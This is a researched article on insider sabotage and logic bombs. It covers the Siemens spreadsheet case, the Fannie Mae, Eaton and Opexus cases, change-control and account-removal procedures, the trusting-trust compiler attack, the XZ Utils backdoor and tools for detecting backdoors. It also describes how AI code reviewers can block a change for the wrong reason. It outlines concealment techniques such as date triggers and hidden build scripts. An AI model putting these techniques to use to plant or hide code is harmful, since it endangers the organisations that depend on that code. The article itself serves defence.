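This experiment is better evidence about network activity than any collection of past cases, because it compares people doing the same task with different intentions. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the participants were stealing information. They were also acting at the researchers' request, so the experiment could not show how many resentful administrators are harmless.

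A study that followed staff and waited for attacks would need a very large number of participants. At the rate in the example, following 10,000 people for ten years would produce about ten saboteurs. *SoK*, a 2025 review of research on the psychology of insider threats, still found gaps in the evidence and called for stronger theory.

### Support, surveillance or a closer look at the code

A 0.16% chance that someone is a saboteur justifies offering them help, but not investigating them as a suspect. An employer can help 500 unhappy people without regretting it if all of them are innocent. Investigating all 500 would do a great deal of harm and find one saboteur at most.

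**Support and fair treatment** are therefore the best responses when the evidence is weak. Keeney and colleagues recommend a formal grievance procedure, a way for staff to report worrying behaviour, possibly anonymously, and a set routine for following up with anyone who has had a setback at work. If the routine applies to everybody, each person has less reason to feel singled out. Moore and colleagues add regular reviews that keep expectations realistic, rules that managers enforce consistently, and counselling for personal or work problems.

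The evidence that this prevents sabotage is thin. Moore and colleagues say their countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the case files rarely showed what would have worked. Gardner and colleagues, whose 2021 guide is CERT's most recent edition, report a survey of organisations that run insider-risk programmes. Computer misbehaviour was less frequent where staff felt better supported. But the survey had only 23 responses and measured misbehaviour in general, which is far more common than sabotage. The misbehaviour could also be the cause, if managers become less supportive after staff misbehave.

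A grievance procedure can also fail. The same guide describes a lead software engineer at a government agency who learned that her employer planned to outsource her project, demote her and cut her pay. She wrote obscure code to obstruct the handover and filed a grievance, which the agency rejected. She then resigned, keeping an encrypted copy of the source code and deleting the only other copy. The program, part of a safety-related system, kept running, but nobody could fix its faults, and it took nine months to get the key from her. A fairer decision might have changed her mind, but a second copy of the code held by someone else would have protected the agency either way.

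The best argument for **surveillance of people** is the trust trap, since an employer who never looks will never find anything. The technician with the modems had put his threats in emails, but he was unusual. In the 2005 study, 58% of the insiders had expressed grievances, hostile feelings or an interest in causing harm. Of these, 92% had done so in speech and only 12% by email, so reading everyone's email would have turned up such messages in about 7% of cases. The share would presumably be higher now that so much office talk takes place in writing, but someone would also have to read more harmless complaints.

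Monitoring burdens everyone under observation. Moore and colleagues warn that staff who feel "Big Brother" watching them lose morale and work less well. Practitioners in another survey that Gardner and colleagues cite worried about employees' rights, productivity, trust and the loss of good staff. Under European data-protection law, an employer may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and can't freely reuse personnel records for something else. Investigating staff could also add to the risk of sabotage. In CERT's own model, unfair sanctions are among the things that drive people towards it, and an innocent employee who discovers that the company has been investigating him has a grievance.

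Psychological screening of job applicants starts the surveillance before they are hired. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, considered it for the US Defense Department. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists and concluded that screening every applicant would be premature. Traits such as narcissism are linked to insider attacks, but most people with such a trait never attack anyone. Between 24% and 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. One method avoids this by relying on a clinician's judgement, but it takes at least three hours per person, or 30,000 hours for 10,000 staff. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the most sensitive posts and reassessing people when a specific concern arises, because someone who was content when hired may not be five years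 later.

**Targeted review of technical changes** means examining what people alter on important systems instead of what they say or feel. Every logic bomb involves such a change, even if nobody notices it, because someone has to put the code on a system before it goes off. Only 27% of the saboteurs made technical preparations in the narrower sense, but that figure covers all kinds of sabotage, including spur-of-the-moment deletions, so it understates how common preparation is for logic bombs.

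False alarms also do less harm here. If a reviewer questions a script that turns out to be a clean-up job, the company has lost an hour and nobody has come under suspicion. The rule carries no stigma when it covers every administrator. It does slow work down, particularly in small teams and emergencies, and it requires reviewers who understand what they are reading.

An employer can combine these responses by offering support to anyone who seems to need it and reviewing all changes to important systems, whoever makes them. It can then reserve closer monitoring of an individual for cases where a personal warning sign and a technical one coincide, under rules its lawyers have approved in advance. The personnel and IT departments need to cooperate, because personnel usually knows about an employee's grievance and IT about a suspicious script. In January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure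 Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on setting up teams that bring these departments together, Inside Privacy reports.

In September 2026 CISA revised its general insider threat guide for the first time since 2020, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new edition has more on hostile departures and aims to teach employees to recognise behavioural signs. Employees should also learn how rarely these signs lead to an attack, or better training will mainly produce more reports about colleagues who are going through a hard time.

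## Controlling and reviewing changes: the Siemens spreadsheets

Reviewing a technical change requires a second person who can open and read the code. From about 2014 to 2016, a Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, managed orders for electrical equipment with spreadsheets whose author had locked the code with a password.

David Tinley, a contract programmer, wrote the spreadsheets. He worked at Siemens from 2002 to 2016, according to court filings cited by the security company Sophos. His spreadsheets contained scripts, small programs that filled in current orders from other documents. According to a news report quoted in *Insider Logic Bombs* (Schneier, 2019), the files worked for years and began to malfunction around 2014.

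Tinley had hidden logic bombs in the spreadsheets, which crashed after a set date. *Siemens Contract Programmer Faces Prison for Planting "Logic Bombs"* (Harton, 2019) describes the failures as error messages and buttons that changed size. Siemens could not find the cause and called Tinley in. According to The Hacker News (2019), citing the legal news service Law360, he changed the date to a later one, sent an invoice and waited for the next failure.

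In May 2016 a spreadsheet failed while Tinley was out of town and Siemens had an urgent order to place. He had to give staff the administrator password so they could edit the file, and they found the logic bombs in its scripts.

Tinley pleaded guilty on 19 July 2019 to one count of intentional damage to a protected computer. *After Delay, Pa. Programmer Pleads To Siemens Sabotage* (Santoni, 2019) reports that a hearing in June had broken down over whether the court should consider his motives. In December a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $7,500 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). He also paid $42,000 in restitution for Siemens's review of its systems. That figure comes from a pre-sentence memorandum cited in *Harrison City man sentenced to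 federal prison, probation in 'logic bomb' case* (Signorini, 2019).

### How much of this is on record

In their press releases, prosecutors mentioned only "computer programs" that failed after a certain date. The spreadsheets, the password and the urgent order come from journalists' accounts of the court case, and Law360 is the only original source for much of the detail.

Accounts differ on how often the spreadsheets failed. Signorini puts the interval at about three months, while TNW's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting 'logic bomb' in spreadsheet software* (2019) puts it at a couple of years. Three months is more likely, because the scheme lasted at most 28 months. That allows about nine failures at three-month intervals, but with one failure every two years, Siemens would hardly have needed to call Tinley back repeatedly.

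| Point | Where it comes from | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tinley planted code that made programs fail after a set date, from about 2014 to 13 May 2016 | Prosecutors' releases and his guilty plea | Established |
| The programs were order spreadsheets | Several press accounts of the case | Nobody disputes it |
| He "repaired" them by postponing the date | Press accounts, largely from Law360 | Probable, but with few independent sources |
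| Staff found the code after he gave them the password | Press accounts, largely from Law360 | Probable, but with few independent sources |
| He made money from the repairs | Press accounts | The defence denied it |
| The $42,000 covered Siemens's investigation | Signorini and TNW | Well supported |

Tinley's lawyers said that he wanted to protect his own code and that he never made money from the repairs. They also said that the added code was there to display messages when Siemens employees used the programs incorrectly. That explanation fits the design badly, because a warning about misuse should appear whenever somebody misuses the program, whatever the date. Protecting the code is a more plausible motive, since software companies often sell licences that expire, but they tell the customer, whereas Tinley acted "without Siemens' knowledge and authorization", according to the filing that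 Sophos quotes. He admitted to damaging the programs intentionally, so his motive matters less to other employers than the fact that he could do it for two years.

### Why the faults looked like ordinary bugs

A spreadsheet that draws on other documents can fail for many innocent reasons, such as a renamed file, text typed into a column meant for numbers, or an office software upgrade that changes how buttons behave. Tinley's spreadsheets had also worked for years, so Siemens had no particular reason to suspect him.

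Siemens then asked the same man to diagnose the fault. According to the lawyers' account in CBS News' *Harrison City Man Pleads Guilty To Intentionally Damaging Protected Computers*, he was the only person who could fix the programs. Nobody else could check what he told Siemens about the cause. Each repair also appeared to succeed, which would have made him look more useful.

Saving a copy of each spreadsheet's code before and after every repair, and comparing the two, would have been inexpensive and would probably have exposed him much sooner. If the press accounts are right, the only change was a date moved a few months later, whereas a real repair of a broken link would have changed the link. Even a clerk who had never written a program could have asked what the date was for, and would have seen the same line change again after the next repair. The office could not make this comparison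 because the code was password-protected.

A spreadsheet may also escape review because nobody thinks of it as software. A company that requires two people to approve a change to its website may let one contractor maintain the spreadsheet that runs its ordering.

Sophos suggests treating a contractor's refusal to show a client the code as a warning sign. The Sophos writer doubts that an organisation should adopt code review just to catch saboteurs, since programmers produce plenty of faults by accident. This is sensible, because sabotage is so rare that most of the benefit of review has to come from catching honest mistakes. A second person who understood the spreadsheets would also have been useful if Tinley had fallen ill.

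### Fifteen cases and no working check

CERT had described the same weakness in 2008. Cappelli and colleagues concluded that, in each of the fifteen cases in which insiders used programming techniques, change controls might have revealed the modification before the malicious code went into use. Some victims already had tools that tracked and logged changes to critical software, but either the tools allowed a release without a trusted second person's approval or nobody audited the logs for unauthorised changes.

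The word "each" is somewhat too strong. In one of the fifteen cases, a dismissed developer logged in remotely and put pornographic images on his former employer's website. In another, a salesman installed a keystroke recorder that an accomplice had emailed to him. Requiring approval for software releases would not have stopped either of them, although software that detects altered files might have caught both. The conclusion is better supported for the other thirteen cases, in which the insider altered programs that were already on the system.

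The smallest of these alterations hid a fraud for more than two years. An IT manager at a state agency "commented out" one line of a program, marking it so that the computer would ignore it. The line had notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function. After he compiled and released the altered program, he could change information in the system without alerting anyone. A colleague who compared the old and new versions would have seen the one disabled line, probably near a word such as "security". Someone who read only the new version could easily have missed it.

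Another IT manager removed one line from a program that copied password changes between the production and development systems. The program then saved every old and new password in a readable file. No one else on the staff knew the program existed, so a review rule could not have helped until somebody put the program on a list.

The employer of the programmer behind the stray letter "i" did use a version-control system, which records who changed what. But he had used his boss's username, so the system recorded the change under his boss's name. If the boss had also been the approver, the programmer could have approved his own change. Approvers should therefore have to prove their identity each time they approve a change, for example with a physical security key they carry, and the system should notify the person in whose name it records a change.

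### A procedure that addresses these failures

CERT's recommendations cover separating duties, controlling changes and auditing what people do. Together with the Siemens case, they suggest the following procedure.

1. Somebody lists all the code that the organisation depends on, including spreadsheets, maintenance scripts and small programs that only one person remembers. Each item gets an owner and a second person who can read it.
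2. The release tool refuses any change that only its author has approved. A written rule isn't enough, and a ban on releasing scripts did not stop a contractor at the mortgage company Fannie Mae from planting a logic bomb in 2008. If the author edits the change after approval, the approval lapses.
3. Someone other than the author chooses the reviewer, or the tool picks one from a list of people who know the system. An author who can choose will tend to go to a friend or to whoever is busiest, and a saboteur has more reason than most to do so.
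4. Nobody edits production systems directly. Changes arrive only through the release tool, and a separate program regularly compares the files on each machine with the approved versions. It sends any difference to a person who does not administer that machine.
5. Contracts give the client ownership of contractors' code, or at least the right to read and change it. The client keeps a readable copy and any passwords, and has one of its own people install the program from that copy before making the final payment.
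6. In an emergency, one person may make a change alone, but the tool records it and someone else reviews it within a fixed time, such as the next working day. If nobody does, the system should alert a manager.

The fourth step matters most against administrators with root access. Cappelli and colleagues accept that an organisation can't monitor every transaction, but ask it to monitor at least the software it couldn't operate without. The comparison, like the logs, belongs on a computer these administrators don't control.

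The emergency rule needs care, because people can use urgency as an excuse to skip review. At Siemens the emergency had the opposite effect, because someone new saw the code. An organisation can get the same benefit deliberately by giving every third or fourth repair to someone who did not write the program.

CERT also recommends that independent testers check each release of a critical system. Testers who used the monitored function and checked that the notice reached the security office would have caught the commented-out line. To catch Tinley's code, they would have had to move the date forward.

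All of this takes time. A two-person firm may have nobody to review its only programmer's work, but it could pay an outside programmer to read the changes once a month. Harmful code could still go unread for up to a month, but that is much shorter than the roughly two years Tinley's code stayed in use.

### What human reviewers miss

A second approver helps only if that person notices the problem. Researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

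Part of the reason is that reviewers are looking for other things, perhaps whether the code works or whether a colleague could maintain it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not at first mention security as a focus of their reviews.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of telling reviewers to look for security problems. They gave 150 people, most of them with several years' professional experience, a 160-line change with two flaws to a program that registers users of a website. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security issues, and two of them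 also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to suit the code.

| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

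The one-sentence instruction made a very large difference. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that regularly emailed its staff about such leaks. Another participant, who missed the weak method, had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment", which helps a saboteur if everyone involved assumes it.

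Even the instructed reviewers missed the logged password more than half the time. Adding a second reviewer should help. If each has a 46% chance of finding a flaw and their chances are independent, the probability that both miss it is:

(1 − 0.46) × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.29

Two reviewers would then find it about 71% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for the next. A second uninstructed reviewer would add almost nothing, since two people with a 3% chance each would still miss the flaw 94% of the time.

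In records of past reviews, reviewers were also less likely to identify a security defect when the change touched more files and directories. An approver should therefore be free to send back a very large change and ask for it in smaller pieces.

None of these experiments used a logic bomb; they used the kind of flaws that programmers introduce by mistake. A saboteur can disguise his work, which should make it harder to find. But noticing that an order spreadsheet stops working after a certain date mostly takes curiosity, rather than the specialist knowledge needed to recognise a weak password method. Since a specific instruction helped so much in the experiment, it seems worth telling reviewers to ask about the business purpose of every condition that involves a date, a user's account or a particular machine, though nobody appears to have measured how well that works.

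### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

AI models now do much of this reading. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, showing that monthly commits, or recorded changes, rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. People cannot read all of these closely, so automated reviewers increasingly determine which changes a person looks at.

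Chen and colleagues examined whether these reviewers flag the right problem. In one change to a real project, the program never checked who owned the data, so a user could supply an identifier that fetched data from somebody else's project. An AI reviewer blocked the change over a different problem, the way the program displayed secrets on the user's screen, and fixing that would still have let users fetch other people's data.

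They therefore gave a review full credit only if it blocked the change, named the actual vulnerability and supported the finding with evidence from the code. They compared their own reviewer, PRGuard, with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial one, on twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects. Each blocked ten of the twelve changes, but PRGuard earned full credit for all ten and CodeRabbit for only four. PRGuard's lead is inflated because it had originally found these twelve vulnerabilities. Even allowing for that bias, six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks gave the wrong reason or lacked the evidence to support the right one.

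Both tools had particular trouble with missing code. Of fourteen changes that lacked a necessary check, both tools blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the actual vulnerabilities as the other tool. Human reviewers also have trouble noticing when necessary code is missing.

A reviewer may reject a sabotaged change because of a harmless problem without noticing the sabotage. The author can then fix that problem, resubmit the change and perhaps get it approved with the harmful part intact. The person who approves the second version should therefore read the whole change again, not just the correction.

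Chen and colleagues also designed their test assuming that the author of a code change might be hostile. That author writes the description, the code comments and often the tests, so reviewers, including human ones, should check any claim in them against the program itself. If the author comments that a script deletes only temporary files, for example, the reviewer should read the code to confirm it.

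PRGuard found twelve vulnerabilities that people had already had a chance to catch, which is a good argument for using such tools. An AI reviewer also isn't affected by fatigue or personal obligations to the author. But the person under review must not control it. An administrator who can edit the tool's instructions or switch it off for one release has the same advantage as one who can approve his own work. The same applies at a company that uses AI models to review the code it uses to train new ones.

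### From the reviewed source to the running program

Reviewers read source code, the text programmers write. For many programs, a compiler translates this text into the instructions the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in three steps how somebody could exploit the fact that a compiler is itself a program, in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

1. Someone alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source is clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the trick.
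2. He adds a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both alterations into the result.
3. He builds this compiler once, installs it and restores its original source code.

All the source code is now clean. But people use the installed compiler to build the next one, so each new compiler inherits both alterations and each new login program accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code.

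In 2005, the computer scientist David Wheeler worked out a defence he called diverse double-compiling. The investigator builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to build the same source code again. If no one has tampered with the suspect compiler, the output of the second build should be identical to it, bit for bit. A saboteur could defeat the test only by tampering with both compilers in matching ways.

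Few insiders would go to such lengths, and most don't need to. An insider may control any of the build scripts, packaging steps and servers between the approved source and the running program.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools present on most Linux systems, exploited this gap. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become a maintainer with the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Tan published two versions that contained the backdoor. The harmful code was in the public source repository, but it was inactive and hidden inside compressed files that looked like test data. The altered build script that unpacked it was only in the release package that Linux distributions download and build, so a reviewer who read the repository would have found no instruction that activated the hidden code.

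On some systems the remote-login program OpenSSH loaded the altered library, which let anyone with the right secret key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that the attackers embedded the backdoor in the repository, which is true of the dormant code but not of the script that made it work.

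Nobody knows who Jia Tan is, but Tan had an insider's access. Tan could write the code, assemble the release and publish it alone, much as the IT manager at the state agency could edit, compile and release his own program.

### Building the program twice

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because the tools record the time, the name of the folder or the order in which the disk lists the files. Programmers remove these details or set them to constant values. A second person can then build the program on a separate machine and compare the two files, usually by their fingerprints. These are short values calculated from a file's contents that change if any part of the file does. If the fingerprints differ, somebody has to explain why before the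 release goes out.

This only helps if both people start from the reviewed source. Two Linux distributions that each built XZ Utils from the published package could have obtained identical files, both with the backdoor. To catch it, someone would have had to recreate the release package from the repository and compare it with the published one. That comparison would have revealed the altered script, but probably among routine differences, because release packages at the time commonly contained generated files that were not in the repository. A reviewer would have had to tell the harmful difference from the routine ones.

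A reproducible build also can't reveal a logic bomb in source code that a reviewer has approved, because the second build will contain the bomb too. If both builders use the same corrupted compiler, their files will still match, which is the problem Thompson described. The method checks whether the program matches its source, so someone still has to read the source to look for sabotage.

The equivalent check is simpler for scripts such as Tinley's, which run without a separate build. The organisation keeps a fingerprint of the approved spreadsheet's code and compares it with the fingerprint of the code in the copy staff are using. The fingerprints must cover only the scripts, because the data in the spreadsheet changes all day.

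Another approach compares what two versions of a program do. Lily, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, feeds the new version automatically varied inputs for ten minutes and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and did not occur when the old version received the same input. Because Lily runs the finished program, it can catch tampering that happened after the review.

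One of the test cases was vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. In 2011, attackers replaced its official download with a version that gave them full control of the server when they entered a username containing ":)". The new release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily reduced the code a person had to read to seven lines in one file.

Kokkonis and colleagues planted or reproduced backdoors in 13 open-source programs. Lily detected them in 90% of 260 runs on individual changes and 83% of 1,000 runs on full releases. On harmless versions, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of 8,640 runs on individual changes and 4.3% of 1,000 runs on full releases. A team that makes 50 changes a day would get a false alarm about once every ten days, so somebody could investigate each one.

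Lily works by varying inputs, and every trigger in these tests was an input, such as a username, a network command or a value inside an image file. A bomb triggered by a date would normally stay dormant for the ten minutes unless the tester also changed the clock.

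## Removing a departing insider's access: Fannie Mae, 2008

Rajendrasinh Makwana planted a logic bomb at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae a few hours after losing his job there. A manager had dismissed him soon after lunch, but his account, which had root access to the company's servers, kept working until late in the evening.

He was a Unix engineer employed by the contracting firm OmniTech and had worked at Fannie Mae's data centre in Urbana, Maryland, for about three years. In *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (2009), FBI agent Jessica Nye reconstructed his last day from logs and interviews. She referred to Fannie Mae as "ABC", but Prince (2009) named the company in *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb*.

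| Time on 24 October 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00–1:30 pm | A manager tells Makwana that this is his last day |
| About 2:00 | Makwana emails OmniTech to say he has lost the job |
| 2:00–2:30 | Fannie Mae tells him to hand in his laptop, badge and other equipment by the end of the day |
| 2:53 | He logs in to a development server from the laptop and gains root access |
| 3:01–3:32 | He browses the web from the same laptop |
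| About 4:30 | The laptop records its last activity |
| About 4:45 | He hands in the laptop and badge |
| Late evening | The procurement department closes his access |

The laptop's last activity came 97 minutes after the root login. That is a short time to write several linked scripts meant for thousands of servers, so Makwana may have drafted some of them beforehand. He did not seem surprised when the manager dismissed him, and in an email sent that day or in the few days before, he told relatives in India not to return to the United States. Neither fact proves that he planned the sabotage before he was dismissed, because he had made a serious mistake at work two weeks earlier and may have expected to be dismissed.

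The account stayed open because the procurement department controlled access for contractors' staff, and the manager who dismissed him worked elsewhere in the company. Procurement also told OmniTech about the dismissal, apparently that afternoon, so the department probably knew hours before it closed the account.

*United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (Boggs, 2015), an appeal-court opinion, describes a similar gap at Toyota. A contractor lost his job with GlobalSource IT one evening in August 2012. A few hours later, an attack from his Toyota laptop and account took down several of the carmaker's servers. When one company employs a contractor and another runs his account, each may assume that the other has closed it.

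### A ban the servers did not enforce

On 10 or 11 October, Makwana wrote a script that changed settings on the Unix servers without his supervisor's permission. Nye says Makwana did this by mistake and without malice. Fannie Mae let him keep writing scripts but barred him from releasing them. Two weeks later, it dismissed him over the incident.

Makwana kept his root access despite the ban, so he could do everything on 24 October that he could do on 9 October. A ban like this works only if the employee wants to keep his job. It might well have prevented another honest mistake, but by the afternoon of the 24th Makwana had lost his job. His managers also had recent evidence that he could make unauthorised changes to the servers, because he had just made one.

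To enforce the ban, Fannie Mae could have removed his rights on the production servers and left him an account for development work. He could still have written destructive files on the development server, but he could not have made a production server run them. Only ten to twenty people had access to the production server he used, so removing him should have been quick. The main drawback would have been extra work for his colleagues, who would have had to release his scripts and take over any repairs that needed root access.

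### What the code would have done

Every morning at nine, a script on that production server checked that each of the company's servers had two working connections to the shared storage. Makwana's code was at the bottom of this script, below about a page of blank lines. Anyone who opened the file would have seen the check followed by blank space, and would probably have assumed the script ended there.

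The script did its normal work first. The added code then fetched a small file from the development server. That file checked the date and stopped unless it was 31 January 2009. Fannie Mae's own schedule restarted the code each day, so Makwana did not need to build a persistence mechanism. The code had presumably run on at least four mornings before anyone found it, and nothing had gone wrong.

The code was set to run on 31 January, a Saturday, when fewer engineers would have been at work. It would first have stopped the monitoring system from sending alerts for 61 minutes and blocked logins to the main production server and its backup. It would then have spread to about 4,000 servers, disabled logins there and cleared the logs, including the record of Makwana's session on 24 October. An engineer who tried to log in would have seen the words "Server Graveyard". Next, the code would have overwritten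 the company's data with zeros, destroyed the backup software and switched the servers off, so that someone would have had to visit a data centre to turn them back on. A second run from another server would have caught any machines the first had missed.

*Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, 2010) lists almost 5,000 servers on the network. Fannie Mae's engineers expected millions of dollars of damage and at least a week of reduced or halted operations. A week looks optimistic, because most of the servers at UBS took about two hours each to restore. At that rate, 4,000 servers would need 8,000 hours, or a full working week for 200 people. The Fannie Mae servers would also have needed new operating systems before anyone could restore data.

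The logic bomb depended on a production server fetching a file from a development server every morning. If Fannie Mae's network had blocked such transfers, Makwana's destructive files would have stayed on the development server.

### Five days later

On 29 October a senior engineer, whom Nye calls SK, happened to scroll to the bottom of the script and found the code, with 94 days left in the planned 99-day delay. Engineers moved the whole script into an archive, and SK and his supervisors locked down access to all the servers while they looked for more malicious code and for whoever had written it.

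To identify the author, they restored copies of the servers from 21 and 25 October and compared them. The later copy of the development server had a new directory containing the destructive files. Its name began with a dot, which hides a directory from ordinary Unix listings. The logs for 24 October showed that those files were created and edited under Makwana's username, from his laptop's network address.

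A root user could have forged the development server's logs. But Fannie Mae staff also had to log in to a separate gateway with a personal username and password to use the web, and its records showed Makwana browsing from the same address between 3:01 and 3:32. A colleague trying to frame him would have had to use his laptop in his cubicle on an afternoon when he was in the building, or falsify both systems' records so that they matched. The files also had short, odd names like those of the temporary files on his laptop, although a colleague could have imitated them.

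The affidavit cites no log entry for the change to the production script itself, and ten to twenty people could have made that change. The case against Makwana is still strong, because the added lines were meant to fetch his files. If the code had run in January, it would have wiped the logs, and investigators would have started with a list of everyone with access to that server.

Within about a week of the 24th, engineers had checked all 4,000 servers and every legitimate script twice. Even at one minute per server, two checks would take 133 hours of staff time. The affidavit says only that the response cost more than $5,000, the minimum loss the charge required, so the actual cost was probably much higher.

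Prosecutors obtained an indictment on 27 January 2009, four days before the trigger date. A jury convicted Makwana on 4 October 2010, and in December a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Timothy Lloyd had received the same prison term for the Omega bomb, which did go off.

### Eaton, 2019: closing the account set off the code

If Fannie Mae had closed Makwana's account at one o'clock, he could not have logged in at 2:53. But when Davis Lu's employer closed his account, thousands of its users around the world lost access to their systems. Cluley (2025), in *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system*, identifies the company as Eaton, a multinational energy-equipment firm.

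Lu's sabotage had already caused one visible failure. On 4 August 2019, production servers crashed because his code kept starting new tasks without ending the old ones until the machines ran out of capacity. *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, reports that the company's investigation found the unauthorised code that had caused the crash and other code that deleted users' profile files. The lockout came on 9 September, 36 days after the crash.

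Prosecutors have given two accounts of the day the code ran. According to the Justice Department, it ran when Eaton placed Lu on leave. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, says that the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Leave is more likely, because both releases give October 2019 as the end of his employment. An employer should therefore take the same precautions before suspending an administrator as before dismissing one.

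The public record doesn't make clear whether Eaton suspected Lu by 9 September. If it did, it closed his account without first making sure that the destructive program he had already planted was the only one. An investigator who finds sabotage by an insider should assume there is more, as Fannie Mae's engineers did.

Investigators found Lu's code on a development server in Kentucky, and evidence that his account had run it on production systems. The 2018 reorganisation had reduced his access but left him the only employee who could use that server, much as the ban at Fannie Mae had left Makwana with root access. Another programmer with an account there might have noticed programs named "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction", and "HunShui", a Chinese word for "sleep" or "lethargy".

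Lu also had time to destroy evidence. Before he returned the laptop, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command that prevented forensic software from recovering it. He also tried to delete two projects. Makwana kept his laptop for more than two hours after Fannie Mae asked for it, and used it to build the logic bomb.

On 7 October 2019 Lu admitted to federal investigators that he was responsible, but he later pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and on 21 August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later. His lawyers said after the verdict that they planned to appeal. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on an appeal.

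### A procedure for both cases

Closing the account quickly would have stopped Makwana, but doing so could set off a bomb like Lu's. An employer can address both risks by finishing the slow work before the employee learns of the dismissal, then closing the account just before telling them.

The removal of access has to be timed exactly. On 18 February 2025, Opexus, which ran databases for US government agencies, dismissed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in a single online meeting. According to the indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice, Sohaib's Windows account was disabled by about 4:50 pm, and he failed to get back in. Muneeb was still connected at 4:55, and he deleted about 96 databases between 4:56 and 5:52. An Opexus spokesperson told CyberScoop that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner". Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer and wire fraud in April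 2026 and is due to be sentenced on 16 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and other charges in May, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

For anyone with privileged access, the employer can take five steps.

1. Copy the servers that the person is able to change, and keep the copy where he can't reach it. Someone else then restores at least one server from it to prove that it works.
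2. Compare the scripts and scheduled jobs on those servers with the approved versions, starting with whatever he changed most recently.
3. Build an isolated copy of the important servers and the central user register, disable his account there, and see what fails.
4. Just before the manager speaks to him, end his open sessions, disable his accounts and change every shared password he knows. The manager collects the laptop and badge at the meeting.
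5. Watch for failures afterwards, and treat any odd one as possible sabotage until somebody has explained it.

The copy in the first step needs to be recent. The Record cites a Bloomberg report that some agencies permanently lost the public-records requests they had received between 14 and 18 February, the day of the Akhters' deletions. The last usable copy was presumably four days old. Gardner and colleagues recommend testing backups by restoring from a randomly chosen date, announced only when the test begins, so that a dishonest backup administrator can't prepare.

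In the second step, the reviewer should look at everything the person could have changed, including jobs that belong to other people. A search for scheduled jobs in Makwana's name would have missed his code, because it was in a legitimate script the company already ran. A program that compares the script with an earlier version would have listed the added lines, no matter how many blank lines came before them.

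The third step would probably have exposed Lu's code, provided that the test included both the servers running it and a copy of Active Directory for it to query. The step can also reveal legitimate jobs that stop when somebody closes an administrator's account, since administrators often set up jobs to run under their own accounts. Finding these jobs in advance helps because a payroll job that breaks just after a dismissal could look like sabotage.

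The fourth step fails if the employer forgets an account. Gardner and colleagues describe an IT director who, about a month after his dismissal, used his old administrator account to delete roughly 1,000 files from his former employer's web server. Their checklist for departing administrators includes shared accounts, test accounts, the accounts that programs use, and the passwords of network equipment. A company like UBS, where forty people shared the root password, would have to change that password every time one of them left.

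| Step | What it costs | What it does about code planted months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable copy | Storage, and some hours of work for a trial restore | Limits the loss of data, but the copy contains the bomb too |
| Review of changes | Possibly days of a skilled colleague's time, without the person noticing | Can find it, if an approved version from before the change still exists |
| Test on a copy | Spare machines and a good deal of work, especially the first time | Can reveal a trigger tied to the account, but not one tied to a later date |
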